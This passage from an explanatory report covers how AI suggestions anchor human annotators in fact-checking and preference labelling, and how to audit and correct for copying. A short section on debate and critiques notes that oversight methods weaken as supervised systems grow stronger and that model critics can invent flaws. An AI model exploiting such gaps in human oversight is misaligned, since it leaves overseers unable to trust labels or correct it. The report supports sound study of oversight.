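In the next round, Jain and colleagues divided annotators into ten groups averaging about 72 people. One group had no AI help. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows individual annotators' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. "Higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from the group without help.

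| What annotators saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations (evidence) | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
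| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (higher) | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (higher) | Lower |
| Arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Evidence was the only kind of help that raised overall accuracy on these sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong, perhaps because the quotations were often useful even if the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

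Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict had a stronger effect in both directions, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Annotators who saw them without a confidence figure were right 69.8% of the time overall. Since the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, that implies an accuracy of about 45% where the AI was wrong, well below the 61.5% that people managed without help.

If annotators reacted the same way to a more reliable AI, one that was right more than about 74% of the time, showing them its reasoning and verdict would produce more accurate labels than showing them evidence alone. Routing removes the items on which the AI is most reliable, so people are left with those on which its verdict is most likely to mislead them. A project that tests a display on all its data but then uses it only on doubtful items could therefore choose the wrong display.

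The case for showing annotators only evidence is not very strong. A difference as large as that between 67.3% and 73.3% would arise by chance about 2% of the time in a single comparison, but Jain and colleagues made nine, so the chance of at least one such result was closer to one in five. When they repeated the comparison with new annotators and a bonus for accuracy, evidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 72.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The harm from the full display is better established, and it appeared again when annotators could earn a bonus.

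### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues then combined routing with evidence. They had people who could see the evidence label each doubtful sentence enough times for a majority vote, and the accuracy of the whole dataset rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. However, some of these annotators had taken part in the earlier experiments, so they had more practice.

By the final round, annotators without any help were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% earlier. That is close to the 75.1% individual annotators achieved with evidence in the 91.3% experiment, so practice may account for much of the apparent benefit of evidence. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

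Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these practised annotators. The fullest display, with the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, and produced labels that were 90.3% accurate when annotators had no help. A developer who employs the same annotators for months is in a situation closer to this final round than to the earlier ones, and may get the best labels by sending them the doubtful items without showing them any AI output.

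### Why a bare verdict looked harmless

A wrong verdict shown without reasons or a confidence figure did not significantly lower accuracy. This seems to conflict with the New York conversations, where plain suggestions roughly doubled the share of GPT-4's themes that the crowd chose.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Annotators did use the bare verdict, since it made them significantly more accurate when it was right. When it was wrong, they were less accurate than people without help, but not by enough to rule out chance. The AI was wrong on only about 110 of the 280 sentences, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The largest estimated drop in accuracy that was not significant was almost the same size as the significant drop for a verdict with a confidence figure.

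The tasks also differ in how easily annotators can resolve their doubts. They can search the web to find out that a verdict about algae is wrong, but they have nothing to look up when they doubt that a quote is about "Getting back to normal". The counting method also matters because *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used a three-of-five rule for the New York conversations, which can turn a moderate change in individual choices into a large change in the combined result.

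Preference labels are more like themes than facts in this respect, because nobody can look up whether a customer with a broken vacuum cleaner should get the long apology or the short one. The result for the bare verdict therefore gives little reassurance about a tool that pre-fills "B".

### Evidence for matters of taste

Many preference judgements include questions of fact, and evidence can help with those. In the leap-year example, a tool could show Noor a quotation about the year 1900 without naming the better response. She would still have to decide how much A's error matters.

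For matters of taste, the closest equivalent is probably a neutral description of how the responses differ. In the vacuum cleaner case, annotators could read that B is about a third as long as A and that only A mentions a refund. But the choice of differences influences the result, because mentioning the refund favours A and mentioning the length favours B. Marked errors alone lowered the scores in Zouhar and colleagues' translation experiment. A fixed list of features, such as length and number of sources, would at least be the same for every pair and would not depend on which response the model scores higher. No experiment seems to have tested whether such a list leaves preferences unchanged.

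Evidence also protects people less when they already know the model's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Participants became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. But in Jain and colleagues' experiment, the annotators who saw only evidence did not know the AI's verdict, so they had no answer to confirm. A tool that offers a search engine alongside a pre-filled label may therefore make annotators more confident in the label without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

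### Written critiques

OpenAI tried another form of help, a model called CriticGPT that writes comments on faults in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it with contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so that the errors would be known in advance. Other contractors then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. Some started with an empty form and others with CriticGPT's comments already filled in.

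Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments commonly kept some and deleted others, and less often reworded a comment or added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than critiques people wrote alone, and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. They were not more thorough than CriticGPT's, however, so people mainly contributed by deleting bad comments.

CriticGPT also seemed to find problems in ChatGPT's real training data. McAleese and colleagues used it to critique answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", then asked people to review those in which it flagged a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

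The comparison is imperfect because the critic selected the answers behind the 24%, and they may well have been worse than average to begin with. Some reviewers may also have accepted a problem that CriticGPT invented, and the researchers do not report a separate check. The result shows that a critic can direct people to answers worth rechecking, but not how many of the lower ratings were correct.

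In the test most relevant to preference labelling, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a model-written critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices, apparently because the model could not find the bugs either. It was an early model, and current ones are much better at code, so a repeat might find a benefit. But annotators would also have more reason to defer to a better critic, which would make their labels less independent.

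McAleese and colleagues assume that finding more bugs leads to better training data, but they warn that critics may introduce new and consistent biases into the labels, which could make the trained model worse. They did not train a chatbot on the assisted labels to test this.

### Arguments for both sides

A tool can also present the case for each answer, so that annotators don't see only one side. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, this didn't help annotators when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Annotators may have ignored the arguments. The display had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

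Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people questions that were difficult for non-specialists, and told them that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Everyone could discuss the questions with GPT-4, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but did improve it on questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

The two results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Recchia and colleagues compared people who read both arguments with people who only talked to the model, while Jain and colleagues compared people who read both arguments with people who had no AI help. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing a single full output with a verdict did harm when the AI was wrong, but showing two opposing outputs did not. Showing arguments for both sides may therefore undo some of the harm from showing a model's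 opinion without being better than showing nothing.

Arguments for both answers also may not hide the model's opinion well, because a model can argue more convincingly for the answer it favours. That may be why they misled all three assisted raters on the question about the hidden basis for a trade.

Researchers have since used such arguments to produce labels without people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has models argue over whether an answer is correct, to help a weaker judge decide on the reward. It treats debate mainly as a way to label data rather than to assist annotators. It notes that critiques help people find flaws but can also include made-up ones. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

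### Answering before seeing the prediction

All these designs try to limit the influence of help that annotators see before they decide. Another option is to show the model's prediction only after they answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

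When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with the three slower designs combined, and 49% without the AI. The slower designs therefore prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy. They did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is evidence for slowing people down, but not for having them answer first in particular. Across all the questions, accuracy was about the same with the slower designs (57%) and the immediate ones (56%), and much lower without the AI (42%).

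The slower designs reduced user satisfaction modestly. On a five-point scale, people rated them as more complex than the immediate designs (2.95 against 2.64) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), though the difference in keenness could be due to chance. People were least keen on working without AI (3.13) and found the task hardest that way. Annotators might therefore object more to blind labelling than to a tool that makes them answer first. Participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose a design.

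### Keeping the first answer

The same figures show why a project has to store the first answer separately. People who answered first did so without any AI, so about 49% of them should have picked the right ingredient on the questions the AI got wrong. If their final accuracy was near the 27% average for the slower designs, many switched from the right answer to a wrong one, and a dataset of only final answers would not include their correct first answers.

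In the vacuum cleaner case, suppose 40 of 100 annotators first choose A and 60 choose B. The tool then shows them the model's choice, A, and 30 people switch from B to A. The final answers are 70 to 30 in favour of A, the same as when half the annotators copied a pre-filled A. Making people answer first therefore helps only if the project keeps the first answers as well as the final ones. The first answers show what people preferred without the model, and the 30 switches show how much the model influenced them.

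For a question of taste, a developer should train on the answer an annotator gives before seeing the model's, because a later switch adds only the model's opinion. For a question of fact, the final answer may be better, since annotators can notice a mistake when the model disagrees with them. The tool has to lock the first answer before showing the model's, or annotators can go back and change it to match.

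A record of edits is not good evidence that annotators worked independently. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that annotators labelling video left only 24.2% of the model's suggested segments unchanged, but notes that they may still have adjusted the model's segments instead of deciding for themselves where each should begin and end.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo used this order of work for a real dataset. Annotators labelled short texts in 11 languages for what they reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. They judged each text before seeing any model output, because the researchers knew of the anchoring found in the New York conversations and among Choi's policy experts. A senior expert then reviewed a random sample and some of the cases where a model disagreed. If a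 case remained unclear, the annotator's original label stood.

The model's disagreements were useful. In the company's older labels for these texts, annotators had rarely assigned an attribute wrongly but had often missed about half the cases where it applied. One text they missed but the model caught was "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!").

However, reviewing disagreements biases the labels towards the model. Any label the expert changes in such a case moves towards the model's answer, while a mistake that the annotator and the model share never produces a disagreement. The random checks can catch only some of these shared mistakes. Each text has one final label per attribute, so users of the dataset cannot see which labels changed after the expert's review. Gao and colleagues similarly advise readers to remember, when judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on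 these texts, that its disagreements with the older labels helped determine which texts went into the dataset. They did not compare their method with ordinary pre-filling, so the project shows that having annotators answer first is practical but not how much anchoring it prevents.

Even annotators' first answers may become less independent over time. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people's first answers drifted towards the classifier's bias as they kept seeing its judgements. Annotators who expect to see the model's answer might also put less effort into their own. A project could check for both effects by never showing predictions to some annotators.

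### Warnings

Telling annotators to be careful is the easiest design to implement, but it seems to do very little. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, had six analysts mark which of 13 topics appeared in school improvement plans. Each analyst worked on some plans alone, some with an LLM's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an explicit instruction to be sceptical because of anchoring.

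The analysts agreed with the LLM 54.6% of the time when working alone, 73.4% with suggestions, and 71.4% with suggestions and the warning. The warning removed about a tenth of the increase, and with only six people that could be chance. The analysts also worked faster with the warning, at 90 words a minute compared with 71 for suggestions alone, though checking more carefully would probably have slowed them down. But everyone did the plans with the warning last, so practice may explain the speed. Akter and colleagues found no significant differences in how often each topic appeared, so the effect on their overall findings may have been small.

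Jain and colleagues put warnings on every display. A box above the sentence told annotators that the AI's information could be misleading, and each verdict carried the words "could be incorrect". Annotators still relied too much on the fuller displays. No group saw the displays without warnings, so the warnings may have reduced over-reliance, but they did not prevent it. The word "Verify" beside every instruction in Skitka's flight simulator did not work either. Bonuses also failed to reduce over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' study, and they did not improve accuracy in the emissions experiment, where Beck and colleagues found that annotators' attitudes to AI mattered more.

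### How the designs compare

The table rates each design by how independent the label remains of the model. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with a known answer, so the ratings are less certain for preference labels. In the fact-checking experiments, every kind of help slowed annotators, and showing search results alone slowed them most.

| Design | Independence kept | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
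|---|---|---|---|
| Blind labels for every item | Full | A full judgement for each item | The standard of comparison in most of the experiments |
| Confidence routing with blind labels | Full for the items people label, none for the rest | Large saving; people labelled 15% of items | Good for facts, weak for preferences |
| Evidence without a verdict | High, although the model selects the evidence | Slower than no help | Mixed; the benefit disappeared with practice |
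| Verdict only | Low | Slower than no help | Weak; the experiment could not rule out harm |
| Verdict with reasons or confidence | Very low | Slower than no help | Good evidence of over-reliance |
| Arguments for both answers | Moderate | A lot of extra reading | Mixed; no overall gain in two experiments |
| Written critiques | Low to moderate | Unclear for comparisons | Good for finding bugs; no clear benefit for choosing between solutions |
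| Answer first, then see the prediction | Nearly full for a stored first answer, low for the final one | A full judgement plus a possible revision | Moderate for slowing people down, weak for this version alone |
| Warning beside a suggestion | Hardly more than without the warning | Almost none | Weak, but three experiments point the same way |

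## Measuring anchoring in a labelling project and correcting for it

Published copying rates come from other tasks and other people, so a developer who shows predictions to annotators still has to find out how often its own annotators copy them. The obvious place to look is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that annotators leave unchanged. But annotators also accept suggestions they agree with. If they copy at rate a, and would have agreed with the model on a share g of items blind, then

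acceptance rate = a + (1 − a)g.

An acceptance rate of 80% is equally consistent with annotators who never copy the model and agree with it 80% of the time, annotators who copy it half the time and would otherwise agree with it 60% of the time, and annotators who copy it 80% of the time and would otherwise never agree with it.

Acceptance rates can still reveal extreme cases. Beck and colleagues suggest watching for people who accept or reject every suggestion, but doubt that removing them would change the general pattern. In their data, excluding everyone who gave the same answer for all ten tables did not change the main findings.

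### Three audits

The simplest audit is a blind arm, in which the project hides the model's prediction on a random sample of pairs and compares those labels with the rest. Suppose the model always chooses the long reply, A, on pairs like the vacuum cleaner one. If 40% of blind labels and 70% of pre-filled labels favour A, pre-filling has raised A's share by 30 points in total, whatever the mechanism. The sample must be random because a blind arm made up of doubtful items would differ from the rest even if pre-filling had no effect. Some annotators should also work blind throughout, so that earlier suggestions cannot influence them.

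In a second audit, staff show annotators deliberately wrong predictions and count how many the annotators accept. This measures over-acceptance, so it needs pairs with a known correct answer, such as two explanations of leap years that are identical except for a false date staff have put in one. The count includes errors due to ignorance as well as copying, because an annotator who doesn't know the date would choose the wrong response even without seeing a prediction. If annotators accept 55% of the wrong predictions, and 10% of annotators who see no prediction choose the wrong response on the same pairs, the copying rate is (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 50%.

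The third audit suits matters of taste because it needs no right answer. For each audited pair, the tool tosses a coin to decide whether to pre-fill A or B. Let q be the share of annotators who would choose A blind. When the tool shows A, people can submit A by copying it or by preferring it. When it shows B, only people who judge for themselves can submit A. Therefore

P(label A when A is shown) = a + (1 − a)q

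P(label A when B is shown) = (1 − a)q

and subtracting the second from the first leaves a.

Suppose the project collects 400 labels in each arm, and 70% favour A when the tool shows A but only 20% do when it shows B. The copying rate is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/400 + 0.2 × 0.8/400), or about 0.03, so the 95% interval is about 0.50 ± 0.06. The same figures give a blind preference q of 0.40, since (1 − a)q = 0.20. Comparing 400 blind labels with 400 pre-filled ones would also give a copying rate of 0.50, but with a wider margin of about ± 0.08.

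These intervals treat all the labels as independent, although one annotator may supply dozens. Beck and colleagues allowed for this when planning their experiment by using a design effect of 1.25, which means collecting 25% more labels for the same precision. Here that would be 500 labels per arm.

The coin toss can't detect effects that don't depend on which answer the tool shows. If seeing any suggestion makes people skim, and people who skim favour the longer response, the share choosing A rises in both arms when A is longer, and the difference between them may not change. A project that also has a blind arm can detect this, because the blind share will not match the q implied by the coin toss. The difference also doesn't reveal distrust of the tool, because annotators who go against the suggestion offset some of those who copy it. If 55% copy the suggestion and 5% do the opposite, the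 difference is again 0.50.

### Running an audit without spoiling the data

Half of the coin-toss suggestions contradict the model, so annotators may notice that the tool has become less reliable and copy it less. A project can limit this by mixing a few audited pairs in among many ordinary ones. The emissions experiment is somewhat reassuring, since three wrong suggestions in a row at the start had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven.

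The labels from these audits should not go into the dataset. In the coin-toss example, 45% of the labels favour A overall, although only 40% of annotators prefer it, and a reward model trained on them would learn a score difference of −0.20 instead of −0.41. Planted errors do more damage, because they always push annotators towards the wrong answer. If the project needs the audited pairs, a different annotator should relabel them without seeing the suggestion. At $5 a pair, 800 audit labels cost $4,000 and relabelling costs up to $4,000 more.

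The project should tell annotators before they start that the tool sometimes shows altered suggestions as a test, but not which ones. This notice may make them more careful, but if everyone on the project gets it, the audit measures behaviour under the same conditions that produce the real labels. The project should explain the results afterwards. It should not cut anyone's pay for missing a planted error, because that would give people an incentive to change correct suggestions.

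### Combining many predictions with a few blind labels

A developer often wants to know what people prefer across a large set of pairs but can afford blind labels for only a few. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use a model's predictions for the whole set without assuming they are accurate. The method measures the model's error on the pairs with blind labels and subtracts it from the model's estimate for the whole set.

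Let f be 1 when the model chooses A and 0 when it chooses B, and let Y record the person's choice in the same way. With N pairs that only the model has labelled and n blind pairs that both have labelled,

corrected estimate = (average of f over the N pairs) − (average of f − Y over the n pairs).

Suppose the model chooses A in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On a random sample of 500 other pairs of the same kind, it chooses A in 61% and people choose A in 54%. The model therefore overstates the preference for A by 7 points, and the corrected estimate is 62% − (61% − 54%) = 55%.

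The standard error is √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N). If the model and the annotators disagree on 10% of pairs, the variance of f − Y is 0.10 − 0.07², or about 0.095, and the standard error is about 0.015. With the 500 blind labels alone, the standard error would be 0.022. The 95% interval shrinks from roughly 50–58% to 52–58%, so only the corrected estimate shows clearly that most people prefer A. A project would need about 1,160 blind labels to get the same precision without the model.

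The benefit shrinks as the model and the annotators disagree more often. It vanishes at about 25% disagreement, because the correction is then as noisy as the blind labels. Preference data can easily reach that level. Even Skywork's main reward model disagreed with about 23% of Chatbot Arena votes.

A later version, *PPI++* (2023), avoids this by giving the model's predictions less weight when they are less informative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the same idea to comparisons of translation systems, multiplying the model's figures by a number λ. Setting λ = 0 ignores the model, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. When model labels are plentiful, the best λ saves a share of human labels roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the model's judgements and people's. In the example with 25% disagreement, the correlation is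 about 0.5, so the model would still save nearly a quarter of the blind labels. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) reports similar gains on Chatbot Arena votes, where adding an LLM judge's choices had the same effect as collecting 20% to 35% more human votes, depending on the judge.

A project can also use the blind sample to estimate the model's two error rates. Suppose the model chooses A on 97% of the pairs where people choose A, and on 18.5% of those where people choose B. If it chooses A on 62% of all pairs, and q is the share where people choose A, then 0.62 = 0.97q + 0.185(1 − q), so q is again about 0.55. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests corrections of both kinds on Arena votes, with a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. That is only about 49 votes for the comparison between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A project can use the formulas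 in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to choose the number of human labels in advance. The paper warns that planners who count predictions as gold-standard labels will collect too few real ones.

### Why the correction fails on anchored labels

Like ABC-Align, all of these corrections need human labels that are independent of the model. Suppose the 500 annotated pairs had pre-filled labels and people copied half of them. The share choosing A would rise from 54% to 57.5%, the measured error would fall from 7 points to 3.5, and the corrected estimate would be 58.5% instead of 55%. Disagreement would also fall from 10% to 5%, and the standard error from 0.015 to 0.011, so the developer would have more confidence in a worse estimate. If people copied every label, there would be no correction, and the estimate would be the model's 62%.

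*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) avoids the need for gold-standard labels by combining several imperfect labels for each item, which may be biased and differ in accuracy. The method assumes that the labels' errors are independent once the analyst accounts for the item and for information about how the labelling was done, so it fails if the labels share an unrecorded source of error. A pre-filled label that several annotators copied is such a source, unless the dataset records what they saw.

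### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Some developers want to stop using people for a task altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether an LLM is a good enough substitute:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the LLM.
2. The researcher sets one annotator aside and checks, item by item, whether the LLM or that annotator agrees better with the others. A tie counts in favour of both.
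3. The LLM beats the annotator if its share of items is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the LLM's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 10 points against crowdworkers, 15 against skilled annotators and 20 against experts.
4. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

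The test has no answer key, so the other annotators' labels serve as the standard. It therefore breaks down if those annotators have seen the LLM's answers. For example, a model might guess at random between two responses while annotators are right 75% of the time. With three blind annotators, the model would do at least as well as the annotator set aside on 78% of items, and that annotator would do at least as well as the model on 91%. The model would fail even with the 10-point allowance. If the annotators had copied half of the model's guesses, the figures would be 97% for the model and 88% for the annotator, and the model would pass without the allowance.

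Passing the test is harder with real labels. Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. None passed on the full data from the one where experts compared conversations with two chatbots. The experts agreed on only 66% of judgements, which makes it hard to show that a substitute matches them. A developer could also abuse the test by choosing weak annotators who are easy to beat, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed and to publish their labels.

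The test also requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in preference projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. With one standard prompting method, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset.

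In most of the datasets that compare AI-generated outputs, human annotators agreed so little that a pass would mean little. Most scored below 0.2, the minimum Omar and colleagues recommend, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In their simulations, even a random model sometimes passed once human agreement dropped below 0.1. A developer could raise agreement by showing annotators the LLM's suggestions, but the LLM would then pass because people had copied it. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors the LLM shares with the annotators.

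A pass against the whole pool of annotators is also weak evidence that an LLM would pass against a minority group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed against the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed against Latinx annotators.

### Allowing for bias inside the reward model

Another approach keeps the biased labels and tells the reward model to trust them less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor β to the Bradley–Terry formula:

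P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))).

Developers normally use one β for every label. When β is near 0, the formula predicts a coin toss whatever the scores, so the label teaches the reward model almost nothing. Horter and colleagues set β separately for each label. An LLM estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, and then

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

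where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a label with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05.

They tested this on questions written to provoke known biases, each with one sound answer and one biased answer, using simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The untrained model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% for a chatbot trained in the usual way and 67.6% for one trained with the adjusted β. Lowering β equally for all labels did not help, since the biased labels still outnumbered the sound ones. For a single pair, one sound label outweighs three biased ones only if its β is more than three times theirs.

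The method needs a detector that can recognise the bias. For 21 types of bias, the LLM detector identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, and the chatbot's share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points. For four types where the detector's accuracy was close to chance, that share rose by no more than one point. The researchers also needed some known answers to choose k and θ and to correct the detector where its judgements were reversed.

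A more basic assumption is that people have true preferences that bias hides. Horter and colleagues admit that letting an LLM overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but defend it by saying that psychologists have shown people to be less rational in these situations. That defence works for a probability puzzle with a correct answer, but it is much weaker for the vacuum cleaner replies, where choosing the short one is not a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them, and a bias detector cannot establish that.

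The detector also has trouble with copied labels, because the response text and label are the same whether the annotator copied a pre-filled A or chose A sincerely. If the detector resembles the model that pre-filled A, it will probably not flag A and will give the copied labels full weight.

A reward model could instead allow for copying directly, if the developer knows what the tool showed and has measured a. The formula becomes

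P(label A) = a × (1 if the tool showed A, 0 if it showed B) + (1 − a)/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

In the vacuum cleaner example, the tool showed A, half of the annotators copied it, and 70% of the labels favour A. The formula attributes 50 of those 70 percentage points to copying. The remaining 20 points come from the half who didn't copy, which implies a blind preference for A of 40% (20/50) and a score difference of −0.41, the same as with blind labels. The copying rate a has to come from an audit, because if the tool always shows A, the labels alone fit equally well with no copying and a genuine 70% preference for A.

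This correction also requires more labels. Even if a is known exactly, it takes about 350 of these pre-filled labels to estimate the blind preference as precisely as 100 blind ones would. The correction also assumes that people copy equally often on every pair. If they copy more on close pairs, using an average copying rate will correct too little on those pairs, which are where the reward model needs the most help.

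### What a dataset should record

Every one of these methods depends on details that a file of final labels leaves out. A useful record for one judgement of the vacuum cleaner pair, from a tool that asks for an answer before showing the prediction, might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Annotator | Code number 118 |
| First answer | B, at 10:42:10 |
| What the tool showed | "Response A", with no score, critique or evidence |
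| When it appeared | 10:42:12, after the tool had locked the first answer |
| Source of the suggestion | Reward model, version 3 |
| Model's probabilities | A 0.81, B 0.19 |
| How the tool chose what to show | The model's real choice, not a coin toss or planted error |
| Final answer | A, at 10:42:31 |

If the suggestion appears before the annotator answers, the "first answer" field should stay empty, because the annotator never gave an independent answer. For a blind label, the record should include an explicit "no suggestion shown" value, so that nobody mistakes a missing entry for a blind judgement.

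The code number lets researchers check whether a few people account for most of the copying, without publishing anyone's name. Omar and colleagues report that many datasets omit it. The probabilities matter because a model produces the label "A" whether it favours A by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping an LLM's full probabilities, rather than only its top choice, can materially affect how efficiently a human sample corrects later estimates.

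The documentation should also cover working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat them as a possible source of distortion that researchers can test for, but researchers can't test for the effect of a deadline or pay rate that isn't documented.

Tools such as Label Studio already store much of this information, so publishing it mostly means not deleting it when exporting the labels.
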